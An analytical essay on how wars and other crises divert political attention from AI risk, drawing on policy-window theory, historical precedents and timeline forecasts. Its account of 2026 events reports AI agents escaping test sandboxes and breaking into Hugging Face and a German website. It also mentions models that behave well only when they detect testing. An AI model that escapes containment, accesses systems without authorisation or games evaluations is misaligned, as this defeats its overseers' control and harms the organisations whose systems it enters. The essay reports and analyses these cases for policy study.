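In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Within ten months they had set up a direct communications link between their capitals and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, and the crisis gave them a reason to finish. To reach agreement, they dropped the hardest part, a ban on underground tests.

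Russia's invasion of Ukraine set back nuclear arms control. The United States suspended its arms control talks with Russia, and in February 2023 Russia stopped taking part in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

The treaties that followed the 1962 crisis addressed the danger that had frightened both leaders. In 2022 the two governments were on opposite sides of a war, and Russia used New START to put pressure on the United States. But arms control had started to decline much earlier. The United States left a treaty on missile defences in 2002 and one on medium-range missiles in 2019. New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, so the treaty had lost one of its main safeguards nearly two years before the invasion of Ukraine.

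### What protected the policies that survived

These cases suggest five things that help a long-term policy through a crisis: binding law, a permanent agency, independent funding, organised beneficiaries and a link to the crisis. Each has failed to protect a policy at least once, and the strongest policies usually had several. There are too few cases to rank the five.

Binding law helps because someone has to act to weaken it. The EU has charged power companies for their emissions since 2005, and companies had to keep buying permits through the 2008 financial crash, the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Carbon Brief lists carbon pricing among the causes of Europe's move away from coal. The law stayed in force, but the crash left companies with more permits than they needed, and the price collapsed and stayed too low to change much for most of the following decade. New START was also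 binding, but it had an end date, so its opponents could let it expire without withdrawing from it.

Some AI policy is binding law. The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act are in force, and since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Most other commitments on AI risk, including the pledge that company heads signed at the White House in September, are voluntary. Even the AI Act is vulnerable where its duties have not yet taken effect. In November 2025, three months before the Iran war, the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months, mainly to ease the burden on business.

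A permanent agency keeps people working on a problem after politicians have moved on, and it gives leaders something to strengthen when a crisis comes. Chatham House argues that the response to the 2008 crash worked best where central banks and regulators already had the expertise and legal powers. Reformers could build on them, for example with a scoring system that automatically triggers stricter supervision of the world's most important banks. By contrast, the Trump administration reportedly left the White House pandemic preparedness office, which Congress created in 2022, almost without staff.

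The British and American AI testing bodies give AI policy part of this protection. But neither has the power to stop a model's release, so a government that wanted to act quickly on AI risk would still need new law. An equivalent of the banking score would be a rule requiring further tests for any model that reaches a set level of ability in, say, cyber-attacks. Officials could apply it during a war without asking a minister.

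An agency with independent funding does not have to compete with more urgent needs for money each year. The EU raised €20 billion for REPowerEU by selling carbon permits. In the US, the Dodd-Frank Act created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and funded it through the Federal Reserve so that Congress could not underfund it in the annual budget. This arrangement protected the bureau's funding for over a decade, until Congress nearly halved the limit on it in July 2025.

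No AI safety body has anything similar. Governments could charge developers a fee for testing each advanced model. The US Food and Drug Administration already charges pharmaceutical companies, and fees from them and other industries supply nearly half of its budget. But a regulator that depends on fees from a handful of companies may become reluctant to upset them.

Organised groups that benefit from a policy defend it because they would lose money or protection if it ended. Makers of turbines, batteries and electric cars now do this for climate policy, but their influence is limited. In 2025 Congress ended many clean energy tax credits early, even though these industries had large factories in Republican districts. Pandemic preparedness has far weaker defenders, because nobody can tell whose lives were saved by preventing an outbreak.

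AI risk has the same difficulty. Testing firms, insurers and some researchers would gain from strict safety rules, but they are a small group compared with the companies that would have to obey the rules. Some developers support rules that would also bind their competitors, but their support is unreliable because their interest changes if a rule begins to slow them down more than others.

Whether a policy sped up depended most on its link to the crisis. Issue linkage means presenting one problem as part of another that already has attention, as European officials did when they described wind farms as protection against Russia. The same argument worked for coal, which, like wind, is a domestic energy source in much of Asia, so officials who link a policy to a crisis cannot control which other policies benefit.

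War gives governments an obvious reason to address AI's cyber-security risks, since testing models for hacking ability serves both defence and AI safety. It gives them much less reason to address the risk that AI escapes its makers' control. A government at war may also decide that security requires developing AI faster and with fewer tests, much as some governments returned to coal to secure their energy supply.

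### Where the comparison with AI fails

Delays do more harm when a problem changes quickly. Postponing one South Korean coal plant by nine months makes a tiny difference to warming over a century. But AI companies release new models every few months, so a safety test delayed by nine months may apply to systems that hardly anyone still uses. The WHO's members took almost three and a half years to agree on an incomplete text. If AI advances as quickly as some forecasters expect, negotiations at that pace could finish after the most important decisions have been made.

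The speed of AI development also makes the climate record less reassuring. Europe could miss most of its coal closure dates and still cut coal generation by over 40% because it had years to recover. The six-year delay between Copenhagen and Paris did harm, but governments could still resume much the same work afterwards. They may not be able to do that with AI if a system they cannot correct is already in use.

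Commercial pressure differs even more. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the emissions that growing energy demand would otherwise add, according to Carbon Brief. IEA's *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans* projects that the world will invest $3.4 trillion in energy in 2026, with about $2.2 trillion going to areas such as electricity grids, storage, efficiency and low-emission energy. When politicians lost interest in the climate, companies kept building these technologies because they were profitable. Some of what looks like resilient policy is the result of falling solar panel prices, although earlier subsidies helped lower those prices.

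AI companies make money mainly by building more capable systems. They have some commercial reasons to make those systems safe, since customers dislike products that lie to them or delete their files. But fixing these everyday faults may not prevent a more capable system from escaping control, and a company that pauses to check can lose customers to one that does not. If government attention lapses, the market is therefore likely to keep reducing emissions but also to keep making AI more powerful.

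Climate policy also has an agreed measure of success. Anyone can see whether emissions rose or fell, even if people dispute the reasons, and campaigners can use the figure to bring a neglected problem back onto the agenda. AI risk has no such measure, so if a government weakened its testing of AI models during a war, outsiders might not be able to tell how much more dangerous the models had become.

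## When crises raise attention to AI

The political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which introduced the idea of the policy window, describes two main ways a problem can reach a crowded agenda. An indicator such as the unemployment rate can get worse, or a sudden event can draw attention to the problem. AI risk has no agreed measure, so people who want governments to act on it depend more on events. A war can be such an event, putting some subjects on the agenda even as it pushes others off.

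### Policy windows and focusing events

Kingdon interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop as three largely independent streams. A policy window opens when officials are worried about a problem, someone already has a proposal that seems to solve it, and the political mood favours action. Kingdon called the people who promote a proposal and wait for such a moment "policy entrepreneurs".

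His term for an event that gives a problem a push was "focusing event". It covered disasters, powerful symbols and even policymakers' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland considered this too broad in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019). Under his own definition, which he and his co-authors restate in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals possible future harm, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. Birkland calls these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will attract.

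The wreck of the oil tanker Exxon Valdez in Alaska in 1989 led Congress to pass the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 after years of deadlock over oil spills. School shootings attract just as much attention but seldom change policy much. After the shooting at Columbine High School in 1999, people blamed guns, video games, parents and school budgets, and Congress mainly passed harsher penalties and funding for school security.

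An industry can also present an accident as a success. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, supporters of nuclear power argued that the backup systems had worked. An AI company could make the same argument about a model that tried to escape and failed.

DeLeo and colleagues cite research finding that single events rarely create an opportunity for policy change, and that governments respond more to repeated experience of a problem. Birkland gives the example of the anthrax letters that Americans received within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Two attacks so close together looked like a trend, whereas one might have been a fluke.

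### Three ways a crisis can help

A crisis gives campaigners openings to link AI to the crisis itself. Military AI is an obvious subject during a war, as are models that can hack after a cyber-attack.

A crisis can also release emergency powers and money. An $8.3 billion bill to respond to COVID-19 became law on 6 March 2020, two days after it was introduced in Congress. AI policy has already drawn on a wartime law. Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, to make AI companies report their safety tests. Rules that a president imposes quickly can also be removed quickly, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

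Governments mostly spend emergency money on the emergency itself. DeLeo and colleagues listed 11 American laws passed in response to COVID-19 by autumn 2020, and found that none was meant to prevent another pandemic. Between March and June, Congress held only three rounds of votes, all on the pandemic, and postponed its other business until late in the year. AI risk is therefore likely to benefit only if leaders consider it part of the emergency.

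Finally, leaders under pressure want proposals they can adopt at once. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which gave investigators wider powers against terrorism, 45 days after the September 2001 attacks. According to Birkland, many of its provisions had been on the political right's wish list for years. Congress did not set up a commission to investigate the attacks until more than a year after they happened.

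### AI targeting and the Minab school strike

The Iran war gave campaigners a chance to link AI risk to the war, because American forces were using AI to help choose targets. On 28 February, the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

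Most of what the public knows about the cause of the school attack comes from officials who told reporters about an internal Pentagon inquiry, which the Pentagon had not published by late October. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese account of the American reports, explains how the mistake developed. American intelligence had classed the school's site as military years earlier. By 2018, satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. Some American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

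The investigators also found that some staff at US Central Command, which directed the operation, had relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and targeting platform from Palantir. The staff had expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

AI's exact role is still disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, while David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a human had made the final decision. Both could be right, since an officer can approve a recommendation with little checking. How much checking took place is unknown. Old intelligence might also have led human planners to the same target without any AI, in which case the software failed to catch the error but did not cause it.

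Some commentary went further than the evidence. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarised the Bloomberg investigation and named only AI in its headline, although the article also listed outdated intelligence and cuts to the office that works to protect civilians.

The strike drew attention to military AI. Less than a month later, Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reported that a Ukrainian drone developer thought the strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But the debate was mostly about human responsibility: who approved the target, who should have updated the database and how far officers should trust software. No one reported a loss of control, which would mean that Maven had pursued a goal of its own or resisted correction.

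The two problems are connected. Officers thought a system was checking something its maker said it was not responsible for checking. People supervising a much more capable AI could make the same mistake and fail to notice that it was working against them. But this connection had little visible influence on policy. Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and used more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Trump and Xi later endorsed the principle that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, which also concerns responsibility for the use of force.

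Linking AI to the war therefore seems to have drawn attention to military AI but not much to AI risk. The detailed reports about Maven also didn't appear until 19 September, when Congress was already alarmed about AI for other reasons.

### How concern about AI rose during the war

The alarm in Congress followed several months of new models and security incidents.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
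|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gives only a limited group access to Claude Mythos | American and Chinese officials consider AI talks |
| July | OpenAI agents break into the systems of Hugging Face | House members propose a "kill switch" bill |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, which is harder to monitor than earlier models | Little in Congress, with the Senate in recess |
| 4 September | Reuters reports that OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May | Little in Congress at first |
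| 8 September | Jacob Coxon announces that he has left Anthropic | Dozens of members of Congress call for action |

The July incident is the closest of these to loss of control. An OpenAI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Anthropic later warned that its own models had also broken out of test environments and reached other organisations' systems. By 23 July, House members had introduced a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

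New models also drew attention to AI. Senator Josh Hawley reacted to one considered too dangerous for public release by saying "It's here", according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026). The administration was paying attention too. A Fortune commentary of 3 August 2026 cited an executive order on advanced AI and security, and plans for Trump and Xi to discuss AI risks in September.

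But attention in Congress did not keep pace with the incidents. On 4 September, Irwin (2026) wrote in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that politicians were focused on other things. Congress could not have reacted earlier to the German incident, because OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks without disclosing it, but the Hugging Face breach had been public since July.

Four days later, Coxon, a researcher who had spent four months at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology might kill everyone this decade. He had given up his shares in the company to speak out, and several current employees publicly agreed with him. His post passed 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

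The calls for action came mostly from Democrats, but also from a handful of Republicans. Solender (2026) described proposals for a special session, a select committee and a ban on superintelligence in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Party leaders showed little urgency, and one senior Democrat on a committee said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong". Even so, LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people familiar with negotiations between Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune said Coxon's resignation was the main motive for their AI safety bill.

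A resignation fits Kingdon's definition of a focusing event, which includes symbols, but not Birkland's narrower one, because it harms no one directly. Kingdon thought symbols catch on when they express something people already vaguely sense, and that they reinforce changes already under way. This would explain why Coxon had more effect than other well-known researchers who had left AI companies and given similar warnings. By September 2026, members of Congress had already heard about AI agents breaking into other people's computers.

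By 11 September, senators from both parties had sent OpenAI separate demands for information. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) connected these demands to growing concern about AI escaping human control. Interest had not faded by 30 September, when Hawley chaired a hearing on "rogue AI" and argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and that senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead.

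On 19 November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, launched a caucus on AI safety. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that their announcement cited the Hugging Face breach and named loss of control among the dangers. Polls had also changed by then, and in October about a third of adults said AI was important to their vote.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two AI safety laws the day after Coxon's post, but the laws were not a response to September's events. The state legislature had passed both before Coxon resigned. One requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess advanced models, and the other creates a register of AI auditors.

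### Weak crowding out, or a second crisis

Interest in AI seems to have stayed roughly level and then jumped after particular events, rather than growing fairly steadily from March onwards. This pattern fits better with AI having itself become an acute crisis than with the war having had little power to displace it. In Puck's polls, the share of voters who chose AI as a top issue hardly moved between April and July. Congress was quiet about AI in early September and alarmed a week later, although the war continued throughout.

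This evidence probably over-represents sudden jumps, because journalists are more likely to report a panic than a gradual change in opinion. By September, the war was in its seventh month and no longer new, so the reaction to Coxon cannot show how Congress would have treated a similar warning in March. The reaction might have been even greater in peacetime.

AI was also only partly an acute crisis by September. It could now compete with the war for attention, but it could not yet force leaders to make decisions. Two companies had to respond to the Hugging Face breach immediately, but nothing forced Congress to act within days or weeks, and many Democrats talked about AI as a priority for 2027. A president at war cannot leave military decisions until after an election.

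Crowding out is therefore probably strongest when AI produces no striking events and weakest just after one. This weakening helps little with dangers that develop without visible incidents, such as a model that behaves well in tests because it detects that it is being tested.

### The case for preparing for an AI crisis

The Chatham House study that drew lessons from the financial crash and COVID-19, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, March 2026), argues more broadly that rapid progress towards international rules may become possible only after an AI-driven crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues do not want a crisis, but they doubt that better summits or clearer principles will be enough without one.

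They give four reasons for the deadlock. The United States and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation. International institutions cannot enforce rules on powerful states or companies. Governments have far less money and technical expertise than the companies they would regulate. Countries also increasingly disagree about basic facts. A severe enough event, such as AI failures that freeze financial markets or a model that escapes human control, could make inaction more damaging than agreement.

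One precedent is the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, which led to binding agreements on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked. Countries could negotiate them through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already existed. Wilkinson and colleagues examine three later crises in more detail.

| Crisis | What helped | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crash, 2007–08 | All major economies suffered at once, and regulators already existed | Stricter international banking rules |
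| WannaCry cyber-attack, 2017 | Technical experts could share information quickly | Reforms in Britain, but few new international rules |
| COVID-19 | Scientists developed vaccines quickly | Divided national responses and weak international reform |

WannaCry was malicious software that locked files and demanded payment. Within a day it had infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries, and it cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Britain then centralised its response to cyber emergencies. Internationally, the attack helped clarify that hospitals should be off-limits to cyberattacks, although governments had already begun to agree on norms for cyberspace in 2015.

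Wilkinson and colleagues identify four conditions that help a crisis produce lasting rules. People must see the event as a shared threat and accept someone's authority to respond. Institutions must be able to carry out decisions, and the main players' interests must be close enough to sustain the change. The Hugging Face breach only partly met these conditions. Members of both parties treated it as a warning about loss of control, and OpenAI lobbied Congress for mandatory safety rules. But no American agency had clear authority to restrict a dangerous model, and the president opposed new rules.

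The cases support a weaker claim than the one about deadlock. Only the banking crisis produced strong international rules, and it hurt all the major powers at once. An AI accident might hurt one country while its rivals gained. Three well-known crises are also not enough to estimate how often crises lead to useful rules, because a fair estimate would include the many that changed nothing. In September, the United States and China agreed to a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, even though no catastrophe on the scale of the three cases had occurred. The agreement was modest and nonbinding, so it weakens the argument only slightly.

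Most of the recommendations would be useful even if the prediction about deadlock is wrong. Chatham House advises governments to draft treaties in advance, with separate parts that they can match to the type of crisis. The precedent is the 2016 Kigali Amendment on climate-warming refrigerants, for which American officials had a draft ready years before other governments were willing to adopt it. Countries could also agree on "red lines", levels of danger that would trigger an agreed response.

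Other proposals concern the first hours of an emergency:

- AI safety institutes would have a formal role in managing a crisis, as well as testing models.
- Governments would have emergency powers that take effect under set conditions, with courts able to review their use.
- Developers would build in ways to pause or shut down their systems.
- Officials and experts in different countries would have direct channels to one another.

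Exercises would also help officials recognise an AI crisis. An official who has never considered loss of control might treat an AI agent's break-in as an ordinary hack.

### Who benefits when a window opens

A shock can also strengthen people whose plans have little to do with its cause. Starting in 1998, a group of American foreign policy thinkers and former officials publicly called for removing Iraq's leader, Saddam Hussein, but George W. Bush campaigned for president in 2000 on a "humble" foreign policy. Several supporters of removing Saddam joined his government, where they had to compete with more cautious officials, such as Secretary of State Colin Powell.

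The September 2001 attacks gave supporters of invading Iraq the advantage. Investigators found no evidence that Iraq had taken part, but the attacks seemed to confirm the supporters' general view that hostile states and terrorists were an urgent threat. The United States invaded in March 2003 and did not find the stockpiles of banned weapons that its government had said were there.

An AI crisis could likewise help whichever faction seemed to have been right, even if its remedy did not fit the problem. If a Chinese model caused a serious accident, Americans might demand safety rules or a faster race to build better models. Opponents of all advanced AI might benefit from an incident that narrower rules could have prevented. A bad government response could discredit those who supported it for years, as the Iraq War did.

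The supporters of invasion prevailed partly because they were prepared, but also because some of them already held powerful posts and the president came to agree with them. AI safety campaigners could have excellent draft laws ready and still lose to a less prepared group with better access to the White House.

They might also have little time. According to Birkland, policy entrepreneurs know that a window stays open only briefly, and their opponents have a reason to slow the debate until people start thinking about costs. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court* warned that a rare political opening for AI law might not last. When Coxon posted his warning in September, the House had only a few working days left before the election. A week later, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that lawmakers were more willing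 to regulate AI but might not do so quickly.

A missed window can reopen. DeLeo and colleagues found that a long crisis can create several opportunities, and a series of AI incidents might do the same. The November caucus is a sign that interest survived the election. But Wilkinson and colleagues warn that a new crisis can close a window. If a war had begun in the week after Coxon's post, it might therefore have harmed AI policy more than the one that had begun six months earlier.

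## How lost attention could change the risk from AI

A war that closes a policy window makes AI more dangerous only if the missed law would have made it safer. The philosopher Toby Ord calls things that increase danger indirectly "existential risk factors". He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction. A risk factor need not cause such a catastrophe itself, but it raises the chance of one or weakens people's ability to respond to it, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) explain in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*.

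Ord took the idea from global health, where researchers ask how much total illness would fall if nobody smoked. He put the total existential risk this century at about one in six, and guessed that removing the threat of great-power war might reduce it by as much as a tenth, or about 1.7 percentage points.

That guess covers nuclear and biological weapons as well as AI, and it concerns a far larger war than the one in Iran. It also combines many causes. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe how a perceived AI arms race could discourage safety precautions, hinder cooperation between countries and increase investment in autonomous weapons. They think an "AI cold war" might also divert resources from existential risks, but they don't estimate how much.

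Lost attention, which weakens the response to AI risk, is therefore one of several ways a war could make AI more dangerous, and regaining that attention would do little about the others.

### Illustration 1: months of attention lost

Suppose a crisis lasts 12 months and removes 30% of the attention that AI risk would otherwise have received. The loss equals 3.6 months of normal attention (12 × 0.3). How much that matters depends on how much time is left before new safeguards would come too late.

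| Time left to act | Share of attention lost |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 3% |
| 5 years | 6% |
| 2 years | 15% |
| 1 year | 30% |

The 30% figure is invented. The model also assumes that every month of attention is equally useful, although the month before a legislative vote may be more useful than a year of general interest. It assumes that lost attention never returns, although people might be more interested in AI after a war than they were before it. It also assumes that the crisis does not change how fast AI develops.

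### Illustration 2: a missed policy window

Attention may matter mainly in the short periods when a law can pass. Suppose there will be two such periods, each with a 30% chance of producing a law. The chance of getting a law in at least one of them is 51% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). If a crisis prevents a law from passing in one of them, the chance falls to 30%, even if the crisis lasts only a few weeks.

This model assumes that a closed window never reopens and that the outcomes of the two attempts are independent. The second assumption is doubtful, because the same president or Senate majority may decide both times. In the extreme case, both attempts would succeed or both would fail, so closing one window would leave the chance of a law at 30%. Washington in 2026 was fairly close to this extreme, since a president who opposed new rules would probably have blocked them in any month. But a failed attempt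 can also produce a better bill and more supporters, which would make the next attempt more likely to succeed.

To combine the two illustrations, suppose each window opens at a random time and a 12-month crisis closes any window that opens during it. Over ten years, each window has a 10% chance of opening during the crisis, and the overall chance of a law drops from 51% to 47%. Over two years, each window has a 50% chance of opening during the crisis, and the overall chance drops from 51% to 28%.

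Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the coming century at 10%. If a law would reduce that to 8%, a 21-percentage-point drop in its chance of passing would raise the risk by 0.42 percentage points (0.21 × 2), or about 1 in 240.

### How much time may be left

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks there is very little time. In November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028.

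Their main evidence came from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November. The group had already shortened its forecasts once that year, when its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

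The Iran war began 22 months before the end of 2027. If these forecasters are right, the table's two-year row roughly fits that war, and the one-year row would better fit a new crisis in December 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much slower expectations. Between 20 April and 11 May, the institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting world events. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. This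 AGI is less capable than a system that beats top experts at virtually everything, so the gap between these forecasts and the faster ones is even wider than the dates suggest. If AGI is 24 years away, the 12-month crisis would remove only 1.25% of the total attention over that period.

Cautious forecasters of AI progress have done badly lately. The same experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. A preview of Mythos had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic.

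There are also good objections to the fast forecast. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, pointed out that METR had studied progress in AI research, which does not show that AI will quickly master fields where data is harder to collect. He also suspected that Anthropic had sped up partly by giving its researchers more computing power for experiments. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times faster, but a survey of OpenAI researchers implied a speedup of only about 1.3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

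Someone who thinks the two-year period has a 20% chance, and otherwise expects 24 years, should expect the crisis to take away about 4% of the available attention (0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 1.25%). Three-quarters of that expected loss comes from the two-year period, so even a sceptic has reason to care mostly about the short timeline.

### Quiet politics

Attention affects who makes the rules as well as how soon they arrive. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. He argued that managers got to write these rules because few voters follow the subject, and that they relied on skilled lobbying and legislators' deference more than on campaign donations. He concluded that "business power goes down as political salience goes up" (quoted in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*).

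*Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) explains that voters have limited attention and so can discipline politicians on only a few issues. Groups with little money can still win if they get the media to cover their cause. Swiss business, for example, lost a popular vote on executive pay. If a war fills the news, these groups lose their best means of influence, while companies still have their lobbyists.

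Other research on lobbying supports this. Mark Smith examined well over 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, had taken a position. According to American Affairs, he found that it tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. Defending existing policy is also easier than changing it. Hillier, in *You (Probably) Don’t Know How Pressure Politics Work*, cites figures in which 81% of American advocates for the status quo reported some success, compared with 41% of those seeking change. The US has hardly any federal AI safeguards, so a company that opposes them is defending the status quo and benefits whenever Congress is too busy to act.

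### What AI lobbying shows

AI companies lobbied harder after the public took an interest in AI than before. One might have expected the opposite if business did best when the public wasn't paying attention. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, which wants stricter regulation, counted federal lobbyists who reported working on AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles. The number was flat from 2020 to 2022, then rose from 1,332 to 3,570 by 2025, or from 11% to 26% of all federal lobbyists. Corporations and their trade groups did 82% of the hiring in 2025.

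These figures count every lobbyist who mentioned AI even once in a year, including those working for hospitals and retailers, and many of them did not oppose safety rules. The figures also measure lobbying effort rather than success. Companies have most reason to hire lobbyists when new rules look likely, which is usually when the public is interested. If a war drew public attention away from AI, the number of lobbyists might fall while each one became more influential. Testing the theory therefore requires evidence of what lobbyists achieved.

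Opponents of state AI laws have had mixed results. In July 2025, when the issue was in public view, the Senate rejected the moratorium on these laws almost unanimously. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order intended to thwart them, which he could do without a vote in Congress. The day before, the lobbyist Bruce Mehlman and technology executives had met him at the White House and successfully pressed for measures to keep America ahead in AI, including more exports of chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025). That meeting was televised, so the opponents seem to have benefited more from access to a sympathetic president than from public inattention.

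The events of September 2026 don't fit the theory any better. Congress was alarmed about AI, but the companies made only a voluntary commitment at the White House. This attention did not overcome opposition to new rules, although without it the companies might not have made even that commitment.

The quiet politics argument is more convincing for the details of AI policy, such as how capable a model must be before a rule applies or who counts as an independent tester. Few voters follow these questions, and legislators need someone to explain them. Sludge (2026), a news site, reported that 11 large technology companies spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and that AI lobbyists gain an edge by presenting their meetings as education about a new technology. A war that leaves journalists no time to cover AI policy would probably help companies most on these details.

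This kind of influence is hard to document. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports 27 patterns of corporate influence, which researchers found by analysing news articles published around large international AI events. News articles can record only the lobbying that journalists noticed, so this method will tend to miss the least visible cases, and would miss more during a war.

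Low public attention does not always favour companies that want weak rules. OpenAI has lobbied for mandatory rules, and Culpepper noted in 2021 that large companies increasingly pursue their own interests instead of acting together, which lets governments play them off against one another. He also cited research on Danish trade unions that benefit from private negotiation. AI safety researchers whom officials trust could benefit in the same way, and might get better technical rules from a low-profile committee than from a televised hearing.

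### Whether more attention would have made AI safer

Some people who worry about AI risk would be relieved if politicians paid less attention to it. A legislature under public pressure may pass whatever bill is ready, as Congress did with the Patriot Act. It could order companies to install an untested "kill switch" and then consider the problem solved, or replace strong state laws with a weak national one. Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, predicts that AI politics "will be about politics, not AI", and doubts that a famous politician's speech about AI safety should count as a victory. Once the parties take up the subject, they may use it mainly to fight each other.

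Attention to AI risk could also make the risk worse. Warnings about the danger can be as effective as advertising at convincing leaders that AI will be immensely powerful. A leader who believes this may decide that their country has to build it first.

As a second illustration, suppose a good law would reduce the danger by two percentage points and a bad one would increase it by one. Missing a chance to legislate would then be a loss, on average, only if more than a third of the laws likely to pass were good. Nobody knows the true proportion, and it probably varies by country and from month to month.

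The objection that less attention could slow the race to build AI and prevent rushed laws is only partly right. A war gives generals and arms companies more reason to think about AI, and the people most likely to drop the subject are those with no stake in building it faster. A war is therefore a poor way to slow the race, and it may leave those racing with less scrutiny. Drafting careful laws in advance is a better way to avoid rushed ones. But the objection does show that not all attention is valuable. If a war cut only the coverage of data centre disputes, the danger from AI might not change at all.

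### Safety work that does not depend on headlines

The engineers who test and monitor advanced models mostly work for the companies that build them, so they keep working and getting paid when newspapers turn to a war. Much of their work would continue even if no politician mentioned AI for a year. If only 40% of the progress in making AI safer depends on public and political attention, the loss in the two-year case falls from 15% to 6%.

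This is largely right as a description of daily work. But while a safety team can find a problem, executives decide whether to delay a release because of it, and they know that a competitor may not delay. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, meaning to get it to pursue the goals its makers intend. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which no company's safety team can arrange. The share of the work that depends on governments could therefore be small in hours and still determine the outcome.

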